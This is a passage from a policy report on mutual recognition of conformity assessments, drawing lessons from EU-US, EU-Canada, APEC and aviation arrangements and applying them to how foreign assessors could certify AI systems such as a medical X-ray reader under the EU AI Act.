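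The annex on recreational craft could help only American boatbuilders, because the EU required assessment by a notified body while the US Coast Guard let builders certify their own boats. Few Americans used it, because they already had subcontracting arrangements with European assessors who knew their products. Then the EU added noise and emissions to its rules for boats. The annex covered only safety, so an assessment under it no longer met all the European requirements, and the annex fell out of use.

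The electrical safety annex failed because the EU and the US disagreed over who would check the laboratories. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires independent laboratories to approve most electrical equipment in American workplaces, and it decides which laboratories qualify. Under the annex, OSHA was supposed to rely on European authorities to visit laboratories in Europe. Fifteen member states sent applications, largely in languages other than English. OSHA rejected several as incomplete, insisted on visiting the laboratories itself, and in October 2000 began charging for the visits. The European Commission thought this defeated the purpose of the agreement, and the Council of the European Union (2003) suspended all of the EU's obligations under the annex.

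The annex had also been lopsided from the start, because American manufacturers had little to gain from it. They could already sell most such equipment in Europe on their own declaration that it complied. Correia de Brito and colleagues cite research finding that the American electrical industry opposed the annex because OSHA's requirements protected it from foreign competitors.

The Commission later asked OSHA to accept suppliers' declarations instead. OSHA refused, and gave its reasons in *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010). American law requires it to give workers a "high degree" of protection and to support any change with substantial evidence, and nobody had sent it valid injury statistics for the European system. OSHA audits each recognised laboratory every year, and the laboratories typically inspect each factory two to four times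 a year. It added that it did not consider the European system deficient for Europe's own purposes. A regulator can thus respect a foreign system and still conclude that its own law prevents it from relying on that system. Orgalim (2023), an association of European manufacturers, has since proposed a new annex for machinery and electrical equipment, under which OSHA would recognise European bodies.

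The medical device annex is the closest precedent for the X-ray reader, and it achieved the least. The negotiators left out high-risk devices. For low-risk devices, the EU let manufacturers declare conformity themselves while the FDA reviewed the products, and the FDA was unwilling to give up that control. Even with two extra years, the two sides never finished the joint exercises meant to build confidence, and they ended up with no designated bodies.

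### Why drug inspections succeeded the second time

The annex on medicines covered inspections of drug factories, not the approval of drugs. Inspectors check hygiene, record-keeping and quality control under rules known as good manufacturing practice. Each side was to decide within three years whether the other's inspection system was equivalent to its own.

The FDA found this burdensome because it had to study European directives and then the laws and practices of every member state. One official complained that the agency had not received enough money for the extra work. Canada, under a similar agreement, evaluated all 15 member states in less time. The European systems could therefore be assessed, although Canada may have asked for less proof.

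Inspectors can hardly rely on another agency's report if the important parts are blacked out. In 2012 the US Congress allowed the FDA to share certain trade secrets from inspections with foreign governments that could protect them, without asking the companies first. After a confidentiality agreement in August 2017, the FDA no longer had to black out commercial information in the reports it sent to Europe, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet.

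From 2014, the EU also let the FDA observe the audits that European authorities carry out on one another, which use 78 indicators from an international network of drug inspectorates. The FDA then reviewed each country's training records, conflict-of-interest rules and sample inspection reports itself. It was assessing whether each authority was "capable", which did not require procedures identical to American ones (FDA, *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Frequently Asked Questions and Answers*, 2023).

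The FDA approved countries individually as they passed. The first group included France, Italy and Spain in November 2017, and Slovakia came last, on 11 July 2019. That was four days before the FDA's deadline, after which the agreement could have ended, according to RAPS's *Germany joins EU-US GMP mutual recognition pact*. Some approvals are partial. Malta's excludes sterile drugs, and Slovakia's covers only certain active ingredients for oral medicines, according to the FDA's page *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*.

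Under the EU-US mutual recognition agreement, manufacturers no longer have to retest each batch of American medicine on arrival in the EU if the required controls took place in the United States. Veterinary medicines followed from 2023, and in May 2026 the FDA finished assessing the EU authorities that oversee them. Since October 2025, European authorities may also rely on FDA inspections in other countries, case by case, according to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026). Human vaccines remain outside the agreement for now.

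The FDA gained from the new arrangement because it could move inspectors from well-run European factories to riskier ones elsewhere. The electrical annex brought OSHA few savings and added foreign applications to process. This difference probably explains more about the two annexes' results than their wording does.

Governments could adapt the method to AI by observing one another's evaluation institutes at work and recognising each one separately, perhaps for medical imaging software but not for general-purpose models. They should not expect quick results, since the first recognitions came nearly nineteen years after the 1998 agreement was signed.

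### Designs that avoid the 1998 problems

The EU and Canada also had an MRA from the same period, covering the same six sectors. It too had problems with medical devices, because Canada wanted control over assessors in Europe. Their later trade agreement, which has applied provisionally since September 2017, contains a protocol that leaves most of the checking to accreditation bodies. A German laboratory that wants to certify machinery for Canada can be accredited in Europe for the Canadian requirements. Canada accepts this because its accreditation body, the Standards Council of Canada, has an agreement with its European counterparts, so officials do not have to visit each laboratory or process applications in many languages.

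Correia de Brito and colleagues considered the protocol a new model and found that it covered more sectors than any other MRA. It was not yet in force, so they were judging its design. The design is workable in principle because the EU and Canada follow the same international accreditation standards. But the protocol leaves medical devices and five other product groups for later consideration, so it has not yet solved the problem that the X-ray reader would present.

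The members of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies, took a more flexible approach to telecoms equipment in 1998. Their arrangement is voluntary and has two phases. In the first, an economy accepts test reports from laboratories in a partner economy, and in the second it also accepts certificates. An economy can choose its partners and can join the first phase without the second. Hong Kong went further and unilaterally recognised all the assessment bodies accredited by APEC economies for this equipment. A similar choice of phases and partners would suit the CPTPP, whose members differ in how much testing they could do.

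ASEAN signed an MRA for electrical and electronic equipment in 2002, under which members accept test reports and certificates from listed bodies in other members. In 2005 they agreed to align their rules for this equipment. Recognition had removed the need for a second test, but products still had to meet different national requirements. Both schemes benefited from detailed international product standards, which exist for electrical and telecoms equipment because the parts have to fit together. Other fields rely more on standards that define terms or methods of measurement, which give two regulators less of a shared basis for agreement.

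#### Cars

Many countries share technical rules for cars. Under a 1958 United Nations agreement, each government chooses which UN vehicle regulations to apply, such as those on brakes or headlamps. It must accept approvals from other countries only under the regulations that both apply. Japan, Australia and the EU all take part, so a manufacturer can get its headlamps approved once and sell them in all three markets.

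The United States is not a party. American law requires car manufacturers to certify their own vehicles, and the government checks them afterwards and can order recalls. American authorities therefore issue no approvals that others could accept, and internal control creates the same obstacle under the AI Act.

When countries rely on the same test, they can also all be misled by its flaws. In 2015, American authorities revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and pollute less during it. European approvals had allowed such cars to be sold across the EU, although they emitted far more on the road than in the tests.

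#### Aircraft

Aviation comes closest to recognition above a safety baseline. Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries must recognise one another's certificates of airworthiness if the requirements for issuing them are at least as strict as international minimum standards. Each country can still set stricter requirements for its own aircraft.

Under an agreement in force since 2011, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a new American aircraft design, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then validates it. EASA can accept simple changes without its own review, and concentrates on points such as new technology or differences between the two sets of rules. The two agencies meet regularly and know each other's methods well.

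This system did not prevent the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had certified the aircraft, and EASA had largely relied on that work. After the second crash, EASA grounded the aircraft a day before the FAA did, carried out its own review of the flight controls, and let the aircraft return in January 2021, about two months after the FAA. Although both regulators were experienced, EASA had accepted the FAA's error through recognition, but it remained free to act on its own once the danger was known.

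### How a certificate can travel without a treaty

Accreditation networks offer a route to mutual recognition without an agreement between governments. ILAC covered laboratories and inspection bodies, while the IAF mainly covered certification bodies. They decided in 2019 to merge, and Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated replaced both on 1 January 2026, as announced in IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026). The new organisation admitted 156 accreditation bodies in 2025, according to Spain's accreditation body, ENAC. Singapore's accreditation body, SAC, has told customers that existing accreditations and the old ILAC and IAF marks stay valid during the changeover.

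The networks depend on peer evaluation. Suppose a Singapore laboratory tests the X-ray reader. SAC accredits the laboratory, and experts from accreditation bodies in other countries check SAC by reading its files and watching its assessors work. If SAC passes, the other members accept its accreditations and re-evaluate it every few years. A hospital in Toronto can then trust the laboratory's report because the Canadian accreditation body vouches for SAC.

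The hospital's regulator can still refuse the report, because the promise binds accreditation bodies, not governments. For example, OSHA must apply its own recognition procedure whatever a foreign accreditor has found. A regulator may also doubt that a generally competent laboratory knows the importing country's rules, or worry about being unable to discipline a foreign laboratory that makes a serious mistake. And since accreditation bodies evaluate one another, each has some reason to be lenient with those that will later evaluate it.

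Japan considered mutual recognition agreements (MRAs) too expensive to set up and maintain, so for certain electrical products it designates foreign assessment bodies directly instead. By the time of the OECD study, it had recognised only seven such bodies. This method is cheap for the government but can seem arbitrary to the laboratories it leaves out.

### What MRAs do for trade

Chen and Mattoo (2008), in *Regionalism in Standards*, compared harmonisation with mutual recognition agreements (MRAs), using data on trade over time and the type of agreement in each industry. Both kinds of agreement increased trade between participating countries, but harmonisation could reduce excluded countries' exports, especially to markets that had made their standards stricter. MRAs promoted trade more evenly, unless they contained restrictive rules of origin.

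A rule of origin limits an MRA to goods made in the participating countries. If the EU and Singapore agreed an MRA for AI with such a rule, a Singapore laboratory could certify the local X-ray reader but not an Indian competitor's, even after running the same tests. Chen and Mattoo found that under such rules trade within the group grew at the expense of imports from elsewhere. Few of the MRAs that Correia de Brito and colleagues examined have such rules. They would also be awkward to apply to AI, because a product may combine an American model, Vietnamese data and Singaporean software.

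It is less clear whether harmonisation or mutual recognition increases trade more. Orefice, Piermartini and Rocha (2012) used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as their size and distance, then estimates how much an agreement adds. They found that mutual recognition had the larger effect, and attributed this to the recognition of conformity assessment. But Correia de Brito and colleagues, summarising research by the same three economists, report that mutual recognition increased trade more than harmonising assessment procedures did, but less than harmonising standards did. They also report that commitments on technical barriers in regional trade agreements raised trade by about 7%.

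The same OECD survey covers Baller's (2007) study of telecoms equipment and medical devices. MRAs made firms more likely to start exporting in both sectors. For firms that already exported, the effect was strong in medical devices but close to zero in telecoms. This fits the experience of the American boatbuilders, since established exporters usually already have an assessor. An AI agreement might therefore matter most to small firms entering a new market.

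Poorer countries can lose from harmonising too early. Disdier, Fontagné and Cadot (2012) studied Mediterranean countries with EU association agreements. Harmonising assessment procedures reduced these countries' trade with other developing countries as much as a 38% tariff would have. An ASEAN government thinking of copying the AI Act should consider whether its firms sell mainly to Europe or to their neighbours.

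The possible savings are also smaller than "one test" suggests. One estimate put the cost of regulatory barriers at 21.5% of the value of American goods exports to the EU, and 25.4% in the other direction. Correia de Brito and colleagues think repeated testing accounts for no more than a few percentage points of this, and that most of the cost comes from having to meet different rules. They note that estimated barriers were about 19% to 23% in telecoms, where the MRA worked, but only 6.5% in electrical and electronic goods, where it did not. That comparison is weak evidence of the MRA's effect, because telecoms rules may be more demanding. The estimates also leave out the cost of delay, which can be large for products that soon become outdated, such as AI products.

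### Conditions that recur

#### Similar rules

Similar rules make recognition much easier. The EU and the United States agreed an MRA on marine equipment in 2004 with little difficulty, because both already followed the rules of the International Maritime Organization. It covers 49 types of equipment, and products that meet one side's requirements can be sold in the other's market without further tests. In the same year the Commission decided that MRAs between countries with different rules were no longer worth negotiating. Identical law is not essential if international standards supply the tests, as the telecoms annex shows. AI has the advantage of being a new area of regulation, where Correia de Brito and colleagues expect agreement to be easier, before each side has become attached to its own approach.

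#### Stable tests

An agreement that refers to particular requirements can go out of date, as the one on boats did. Agreements on drug inspections avoid this problem because each side recognises the other's inspectorates rather than a fixed list of tests, so an inspectorate can adopt a new method without a change to the treaty. That seems a better model for AI, whose tests change much faster than those for boats. Recognising inspectorates does not help, however, if the test itself is easy to cheat, as Volkswagen's emissions test was.

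#### Trusted regulators

Political support could not replace trust between the agencies. Presidents and company heads backed the 1998 agreement, but half of its annexes still failed to start. The Commission concluded that political agreements cannot guarantee results when an independent agency has to carry them out. The FDA's later audits built that trust. The EU has also had a working agreement on drug inspections with Australia since 1999, according to EMA's *Mutual recognition agreements (MRA)*. However, an agency can trust another agency whose work is flawed, as EASA learned from the 737 MAX.

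#### Liability and enforcement

A regulator that can act against bad products after sale has less need to check them beforehand. When OSHA first considered suppliers' declarations, it believed that it lacked the legal authority to recall, ban or confiscate products, so it depended on approval before use. American car regulators have recall powers, which helps explain why they can let manufacturers certify their own vehicles. These cases support the idea that liability matters, but neither tests recognition across borders. Drug inspections suggest that regulators in a mutual recognition arrangement need not punish firms in the same way, since the FDA and European authorities can take different action on the same inspection report.

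#### The power to suspend

The arrangements that work all let the importing country decline to rely on the other side's assessments. In February 2003 the Joint Committee's *Decision No 23/2003* (2003) removed assessment bodies from the lists for telecoms and electromagnetic compatibility, but both annexes remained in force. The FDA and European authorities can still inspect any factory on the other side, although they expect to do so only exceptionally. This power makes an agreement safer to sign, but a regulator that uses it routinely removes the benefit of recognition. OSHA insisted on its own visits before it had accepted any European laboratory, so exporters saved nothing.

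For AI, the power to suspend would have to work quickly, because a developer can update software in thousands of hospitals overnight.

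## How far apart are the blocs' AI rules, and where could a foreign assessment count?

Governments have found it easier to recognise one another's assessments when their rules were already similar. Regulatory distance measures how much two jurisdictions' requirements differ. To calculate it, a researcher lists the requirements, weights each by importance, and divides the weight of those that differ by the total weight. The result ranges from 0, when the rules are identical, to 1, when every requirement differs.

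The table applies this to the X-ray reader, with two invented countries.

| Requirement | Weight | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of diagnostic accuracy | 4 | By an outside laboratory | By anyone, including the developer |
| Record of the training data | 2 | Required | Required |
| Doctor can overrule the software | 2 | Required | Required |
| Log of results | 1 | Kept for at least 12 months | Kept for at least 6 months |
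| Notice to patients | 1 | Required | Required |

The countries differ on the accuracy test and the logs, which together carry 5 of the 10 points, so the distance between them is 0.5. The weights are judgements, and they affect the result a lot. If the accuracy test had a weight of 1 instead of 4, the distance would fall to 2/7 (about 0.29), even though neither country's rules had changed.

The score also doesn't show which country is stricter. A reader that meets A's rules also meets B's, but one that only just meets B's rules fails two of A's requirements. B could therefore admit A's products without lowering its standards, but A could not admit all of B's without lowering its own. A more useful measure for trade is the share of the importing country's requirements, by weight, that a product made to the exporter's rules would fail. That share is 0 for exports from A to B and 0.5 from B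 to A. Sometimes neither side is stricter overall. In the earlier example, the EU required more sensitivity and Singapore more specificity, so a product made for either market could fail in the other.

Even a very low score does not guarantee recognition, because a single difference can prevent it. For example, the EU bans most AI systems that infer employees' emotions at work, so a foreign monitoring tool that does this could meet every other EU requirement and still be illegal there. Such a ban is an obstacle to recognising another country's rules, but much less of an obstacle to recognising its assessors, who could apply the EU ban themselves and reject the product.

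### Existing measures

The OECD uses a weighted share of this kind to compare countries' rules on trade in services. UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, has compared rules for goods by checking whether two countries apply the same types of measure to the same product. UNCTAD's method treats two countries as alike if both require a test, even if a product could pass one test and fail the other. Neither organisation designed its method for AI laws.

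The closest equivalent for AI is *AI Robustness, Security and Safety* (Giardini, Jenzer and Pagnacco, 2024), written for Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. It starts from an OECD principle that AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lifetime. It identifies the requirements in national rulebooks that put this principle into practice and uses a heatmap to show how they differ. It then compares five kinds of requirement in detail: system safety, data security, registration and licensing, prohibitions, and testing.

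They found that governments that had signed the same international declarations on AI safety had chosen different requirements, and even those that had chosen the same requirement differed on the details. The differences in detail matter more for mutual recognition, because a regulator who knows that two countries both require testing still doesn't know whether a test report from one would be useful in the other.

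The comparison has dated quickly, and it mixed texts of very different legal force. For China, Giardini and colleagues used three binding regulations, on generative AI, synthetic media and recommendation algorithms. For the United States, they used an executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and two documents that never bound companies. Some of the difference they found between the two countries therefore came from comparing binding law with non-binding advice.

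### The rules in force at the end of 2026

The next table compares rules written specifically for AI. It leaves out general laws on product safety, discrimination and privacy, which also apply to AI in all seven jurisdictions.

| Jurisdiction | Who is covered | What must be tested | By whom | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Providers that supply AI in the EU, wherever they are based | The most capable general-purpose models; high-risk systems only from December 2027 | The developer, or for some high-risk systems a notified body | Binding, with fines |
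| United States | No general federal law; some states and cities cover particular developers or uses | In New York City, hiring tools, for bias | An independent auditor | Binding on employers in the city |
| China | Mainly providers of AI services to the public in mainland China | Security and content risks of generative AI | The provider or a firm it hires, followed by a review by the authorities | Binding; needed before a public launch |
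| South Korea | Companies whose AI affects the Korean market | No fixed test, but "high-impact" systems need risk management | The company; the law encourages outside certification | Binding since January 2026, with small fines and a grace period |
| Japan | Developers and business users of AI | Nothing specific | Companies check themselves against guidelines | A duty to cooperate with the government, without fines |
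| United Kingdom | No general AI law; regulators cover AI in their own fields | Depends on the field | Depends on the field | Binding only through other laws |
| Singapore | No general AI law; voluntary frameworks are open to any company | Nothing; the government offers a testing toolkit, AI Verify | The company or a testing firm | None |

Most of these jurisdictions require hardly any AI assessment that another country could accept. China has the clearest requirement, but its assessment includes a check for content that is politically unacceptable in China, and no other government on the list would want to rely on that check. Japanese and Singaporean reports on AI systems are voluntary, so a foreign regulator may find them informative, but they do not show that a system has met any legal requirement in Japan or Singapore.

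South Korea's law does not make certification compulsory, but it requires companies to try to get high-impact systems certified in advance, and public bodies to give preference to certified products when they buy. Exporters could benefit if the Korean authorities accepted foreign certificates for these purposes.

The distance between the EU and the others will grow in December 2027, when the first European requirements for high-risk systems begin to apply. Singapore could end up further from the EU without changing any of its policies. A measure of distance therefore needs a date and needs to distinguish between laws a government has passed and laws companies already have to follow.

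The X-ray reader is an exception to this lack of assessments, because all seven jurisdictions regulate diagnostic software as a medical device. Some already accept foreign assessments. Singapore's regulator offers a shorter route to devices that established foreign authorities or EU notified bodies have approved. Great Britain admits devices with the EU's CE mark under transitional rules that last until at least 2028 or 2030, depending on the device. The EU does not do the same for devices approved only in Singapore or Britain. This matches the one-way pattern in the invented example, though it probably reflects the size of the EU's market as well as the strictness of its rules.

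### When the European requirements begin

An AI system can be high-risk under the AI Act if it has a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education or biometrics. It can also be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by a law listed in Annex I that requires an outside assessment. The Act applies to providers in any country that place systems on the EU market, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

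The EU postponed the requirements for both groups shortly before the first were due to apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to its preamble, the EU postponed the requirements because the technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise assessments were late. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the delay gives businesses more time but does not materially reduce the work.

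A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without an AI Act assessment until it significantly changes the design. The Singapore firm could use this rule by launching its reader in Germany before August 2028, although it would still need a certificate under medical device law. The exemption may not last long, because developers of medical AI often want to retrain or extend their software.

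In the regulation, the 2 August 2030 deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities applies only to systems already on the market. A new system for a public hospital or a police force has to meet the ordinary dates. The law firm Cooley describes the 2030 date more broadly, as the new deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities.

### Who can issue a European certificate

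Article 39 of the AI Act sets two conditions for foreign assessors. The EU must have concluded an agreement with the assessor's home country, and the assessor must meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance", according to the European Commission's *Article 39* page. Those requirements apply to the assessor, not to its country's AI rules. They include independence from the companies it assesses and enough staff who understand AI. An assessor that meets both conditions "may be authorised", so approval is not automatic.

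An old mutual recognition agreement on telephones would probably not be enough for a foreign assessment to count under the AI Act. Recital 127 in the Act's preamble, which encourages such agreements, requires the EU to have concluded one "to that extent", which suggests it must cover assessments under the Act. According to the European Commission's page, the recital bases this policy on the EU's commitments under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. Those commitments are mostly conditional, so the recital gives a foreign government a good argument for opening talks, but hardly a legal claim to an agreement.

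A Singapore laboratory can still contribute without a treaty. The X-ray firm can pay the laboratory to run tests, then submit the results as part of its own evidence. Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body runs its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's, which implies it can rely on the provider's tests when they are good enough. A notified body may also subcontract particular tasks to a foreign laboratory, as long as the notified body takes full responsibility for the work. And a foreign testing company can set up a subsidiary in an EU country and apply for designation there. In each case, a European body makes the decision and signs the certificate.

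### A recruitment tool

Suppose a company in Tokyo sells software that ranks job applicants. Recruitment falls under point 4 of Annex III, so the European requirements apply from December 2027. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of systems in points 2 to 8 assess their own systems through internal control. These points cover critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice, so most kinds of Annex III system need no outside assessment.

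The Tokyo company would have to check that its quality management system complies with the Act, examine its technical documentation, and confirm that its development process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation. It would then sign a declaration of conformity, add the CE mark, register the system in an EU database and appoint a representative in the EU. No notified body takes part, so a mutual recognition agreement would not save the company any money.

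Foreign evidence can still strengthen the company's file. New York City lets employers use such tools only if an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. If a European market surveillance authority later questioned the Tokyo company's declaration, a New York audit would be relevant evidence, but it would not be enough to show that the tool complies with the Act. The American categories may not fit the groups at risk in Europe, and the audit does not cover most of the Act's other requirements, such as human oversight and record-keeping.

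In this case New York requires an outside auditor and the EU does not. A single distance score could not show that the EU's requirements are much broader but that New York requires more independent evidence on the one point it regulates.

A simpler recruitment product might not fall under the high-risk rules. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, explain that an Annex III system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Software that puts every CV into the same layout might qualify. The provider makes this judgement itself but must document it and register the system.

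The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to recruitment tools without new legislation. Article 43 lets it do so for points 2 to 8, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity. If internal control proved ineffective and the Commission extended the procedure, an agreement with Japan could become valuable to the Tokyo company. It might also help the EU, because foreign assessors would add capacity.

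### A biometric system

Biometric systems, such as software that reads shoppers' emotions from their faces for market research, are in point 1 of Annex III and follow different rules. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards covering the Act's requirements for the system can choose between internal control and a notified body. If the standards do not exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body. The Commission can also adopt "common specifications", which serve the same purpose where standards are missing.

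The standards that would allow internal control are not available. By October 2026 the EU had published the reference of only one standard, which covers the provider's quality management. Internal control depends on standards for the system itself, such as its accuracy, data and human oversight. Unless more standards or common specifications appear by December 2027, every new system of this kind will need a notified body, and foreign assessors could offer a useful service under an agreement.

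That demand may not last. Once the standards are complete, providers can follow them and assess themselves. If a government spends five years negotiating recognition for biometric assessments, few of its exporters may still need them by the end. European self-declaration reduced the value of the transatlantic telecoms annex in much the same way.

The notified-body procedure, set out in Annex VII, also shows how much access a foreign assessor would need.

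1. The provider applies to one notified body of its choice and declares that it has not made the same application to another.
2. The body assesses the provider's quality management system.
3. It examines the technical documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, if necessary by remote connection.
4. It can ask for more evidence or further tests, and runs tests itself if the provider's are inadequate.
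5. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters.
6. It issues a certificate or gives detailed reasons for refusing. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before it applies again.
7. It carries out periodic audits, may test the system again, and examines changes that could affect compliance.

A foreign body authorised under Article 39 would need to be able to do all of this, so laws that stop data from leaving a country could make an otherwise valid authorisation useless. The European Commission's text also gives the assessor access to the premises where the provider designs and tests its systems. A local assessor would have an advantage, since a body in Singapore can visit a Singapore developer far more cheaply than one in Munich can.

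Even with an agreement, private foreign assessors would still be unable to assess some biometric systems. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority assesses it instead of a notified body.

Under the July 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office, rather than national authorities, usually supervises a system that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If the system needs an outside assessment, the AI Office is responsible for that assessment, and the Commission entrusts the work to notified bodies "designated in accordance with this Regulation". The amended Act does not specify whether a foreign body authorised under Article 39 counts as one of these. An agreement with the United States would have to settle this point, because it could affect American developers that sell biometric systems built on their own models.

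The amendments do make it easier to draft the part of a future agreement that specifies which AI systems each foreign body may assess. A new annex gives each type of AI system a code, which authorities use to describe what a notified body is competent to assess. For example, emotion recognition is AIB 0203, and systems that process images and video are AIH 0204. An agreement could use the same codes to list foreign bodies, so that a laboratory competent in one kind of AI isn't approved for every kind.

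### A medical-image reader

The Singapore firm's X-ray reader follows a different route, because medical devices are among the products in Annex I. European law classifies devices by risk, and software that helps doctors diagnose tuberculosis would probably fall into class IIa or IIb, both of which require a notified body. The reader would therefore be high-risk under the AI Act too, and the Act's requirements for it apply from August 2028.

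The firm follows only the procedure in medical device law, and the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of it. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, mapped these procedures for every type of product in the first part of Annex I. For a class IIa device, they list one procedure based on the firm's quality management system and technical documentation, and another based on documentation and verification of the product.

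The main concern was that procedures designed for ordinary products may miss risks specific to AI. A one-off inspection can't show how a system that keeps learning will behave later, so an assessor also needs to examine how the company monitors and corrects it. The original Act did not always require this for Annex I products, because it added checks of the technical documentation and the system but left the audit of quality management to each product law.

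The Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendments would have added the audit but removed the explicit checks of the system. Jacobs and colleagues warned that this would create the opposite weakness, because an assessor could in some cases approve a company's organisation without testing its AI. Their article appeared on 17 July 2026, a week before the EU published the final regulation. The final text avoids the problem by requiring the notified body to assess the quality management system and keep it under surveillance, while retaining the provisions on access to data, further tests and access to the model.

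Other parts of their criticism still hold after the amendments. Under this part of the Act, a product that contains AI is not high-risk unless its product law requires an outside assessment, even if an AI failure could injure someone. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made medical devices, most of which are exempt from outside assessment even in high-risk classes. A foreign assessor would have no role with the exempt devices, because the EU requires no certificate for them.

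The amended text makes a future agreement more demanding for the Singapore firm. A Singapore body would have to know European medical device law, understand AI, audit the firm's management and return for further checks. Existing European notified bodies must also develop the AI skills. Those already designated for medical devices can assess AI during a transitional period if the authorities have checked their independence and expertise, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

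Any existing agreement on medical devices would also need updating before the AI requirements apply, or certificates issued under it could lose recognition. This happened to Switzerland in May 2021, when new EU rules on medical devices took effect during a wider political dispute between the two sides. The EU did not update their mutual recognition agreement and stopped recognising Swiss certificates for devices.

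#### Changes after approval

An AI system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider described them in advance and the first assessment covered them. The X-ray firm could, for instance, specify in advance that its reader will adapt to a hospital's scanners within fixed limits on its accuracy.

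The US Food and Drug Administration can similarly approve a plan for future changes along with the device, so the two systems are fairly close on one of the most difficult questions about AI in medicine. The plans are not interchangeable, since American and European assessors could set different limits for the same reader, but the firm could prepare much of the evidence once and use it in both markets.

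#### The different route for machinery

Machinery used to be in the same group as medical devices, which is how Jacobs and colleagues classified it. The amendments moved it to a second group, which the AI Act mostly does not regulate directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching AI requirements to the EU's machinery law, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

This change could allow foreign assessment of AI sooner than Article 39 does. The EU and Canada already accept each other's assessments of machinery under their trade agreement. Once the AI requirements are part of machinery law, a Canadian body might be able to check a robot's AI safety functions under that agreement. The body would need accreditation for the new requirements, and the two sides might insist on updating the agreement first. Even so, extending an existing agreement should be easier than negotiating a new one.

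The amendments also require the Commission to compare laws in a way that resembles recognition of rules. By 2 August 2027, it must identify cases in which a European product law protects people at least as well as a requirement of the AI Act, so that providers do not have to satisfy both. The EU allows these exemptions only if they do not lower the Act's overall protection. The same test could in principle apply to foreign laws, but the amendments do not extend it to them. The Commission's decisions will still give foreign governments some idea of what the EU regards as equivalent.

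### ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286

A provider can make any of these procedures easier by following harmonised standards cited in the EU's Official Journal. The European Commission explains that this creates a presumption of conformity, so the authorities have to prove that the system does not comply. Foreign providers get the same benefit as European ones.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not have this effect, because ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard and not a harmonised European one. European standards bodies can adopt international standards in full, and the Commission prefers to build on them where it can, but it decided that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage its AI according to its own objectives. Article 17 of the Act requires procedures that keep each high-risk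 system within the law, including procedures for testing, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC therefore wrote a new quality management standard for the Act, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life, for providers in any sector. The two bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Official Journal published its reference on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the publication five days later.

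The standard that CEN-CENELEC claims "changes everything" covers only quality management, one of the ten areas in which the Commission requested standards. The others include risk management, data quality, accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

The law also leaves some doubt about how far the presumption of conformity extends. The European Commission's request to the standards bodies describes a presumption covering Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which leaves out Article 17 on quality management. The July 2026 amendments, however, refer to a presumption that covers providers' obligations as well as the requirements for systems. The Commission has published the reference to EN 18286, so it evidently expects authorities to accept the standard as evidence of compliance with Article 17. A court might still have to decide whether the burden of proof has formally shifted.

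EN 18286 is useful to the firm in Singapore even without an agreement between governments. The firm can reorganise its work to follow the standard and hire a local auditor to find any gaps. If it already holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it can probably reuse many of those records. The notified body in Europe will still carry out its own audit, but a well-prepared firm should get through it faster and with fewer corrections.

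## How do data rules obstruct shared AI testing?

A notified body that audits the firm in Singapore will ask for data about real patients and commercial secrets, as well as records of how the firm manages its work. Different laws can stop the patient data and the commercial secrets from crossing a border.

| What an assessor needs | Purpose | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | Measuring accuracy on cases with known answers | Privacy law, health-sector law and limits on bulk data exports |
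| Training-data records | Checking whose data shaped the system, and that the test cases are new to it | Privacy law if the records identify people, otherwise trade secrecy |
| Logs | Seeing how the system behaved in use | Privacy law and data localisation |
| Model access | Running tests that the developer did not choose | Usually the developer's refusal; export controls for a few technologies |
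| Source code | Finding hidden functions | The developer's refusal, which some trade agreements stop governments from overriding |
| Incident reports | Learning about failures elsewhere | Medical confidentiality and bans on giving data to foreign authorities |

Source-code clauses in trade agreements restrict governments that demand code, so a firm can still share its own code voluntarily. It may not be free to share its patients' scans, however, because privacy laws restrict whoever sends the data.

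### The main regimes in 2026

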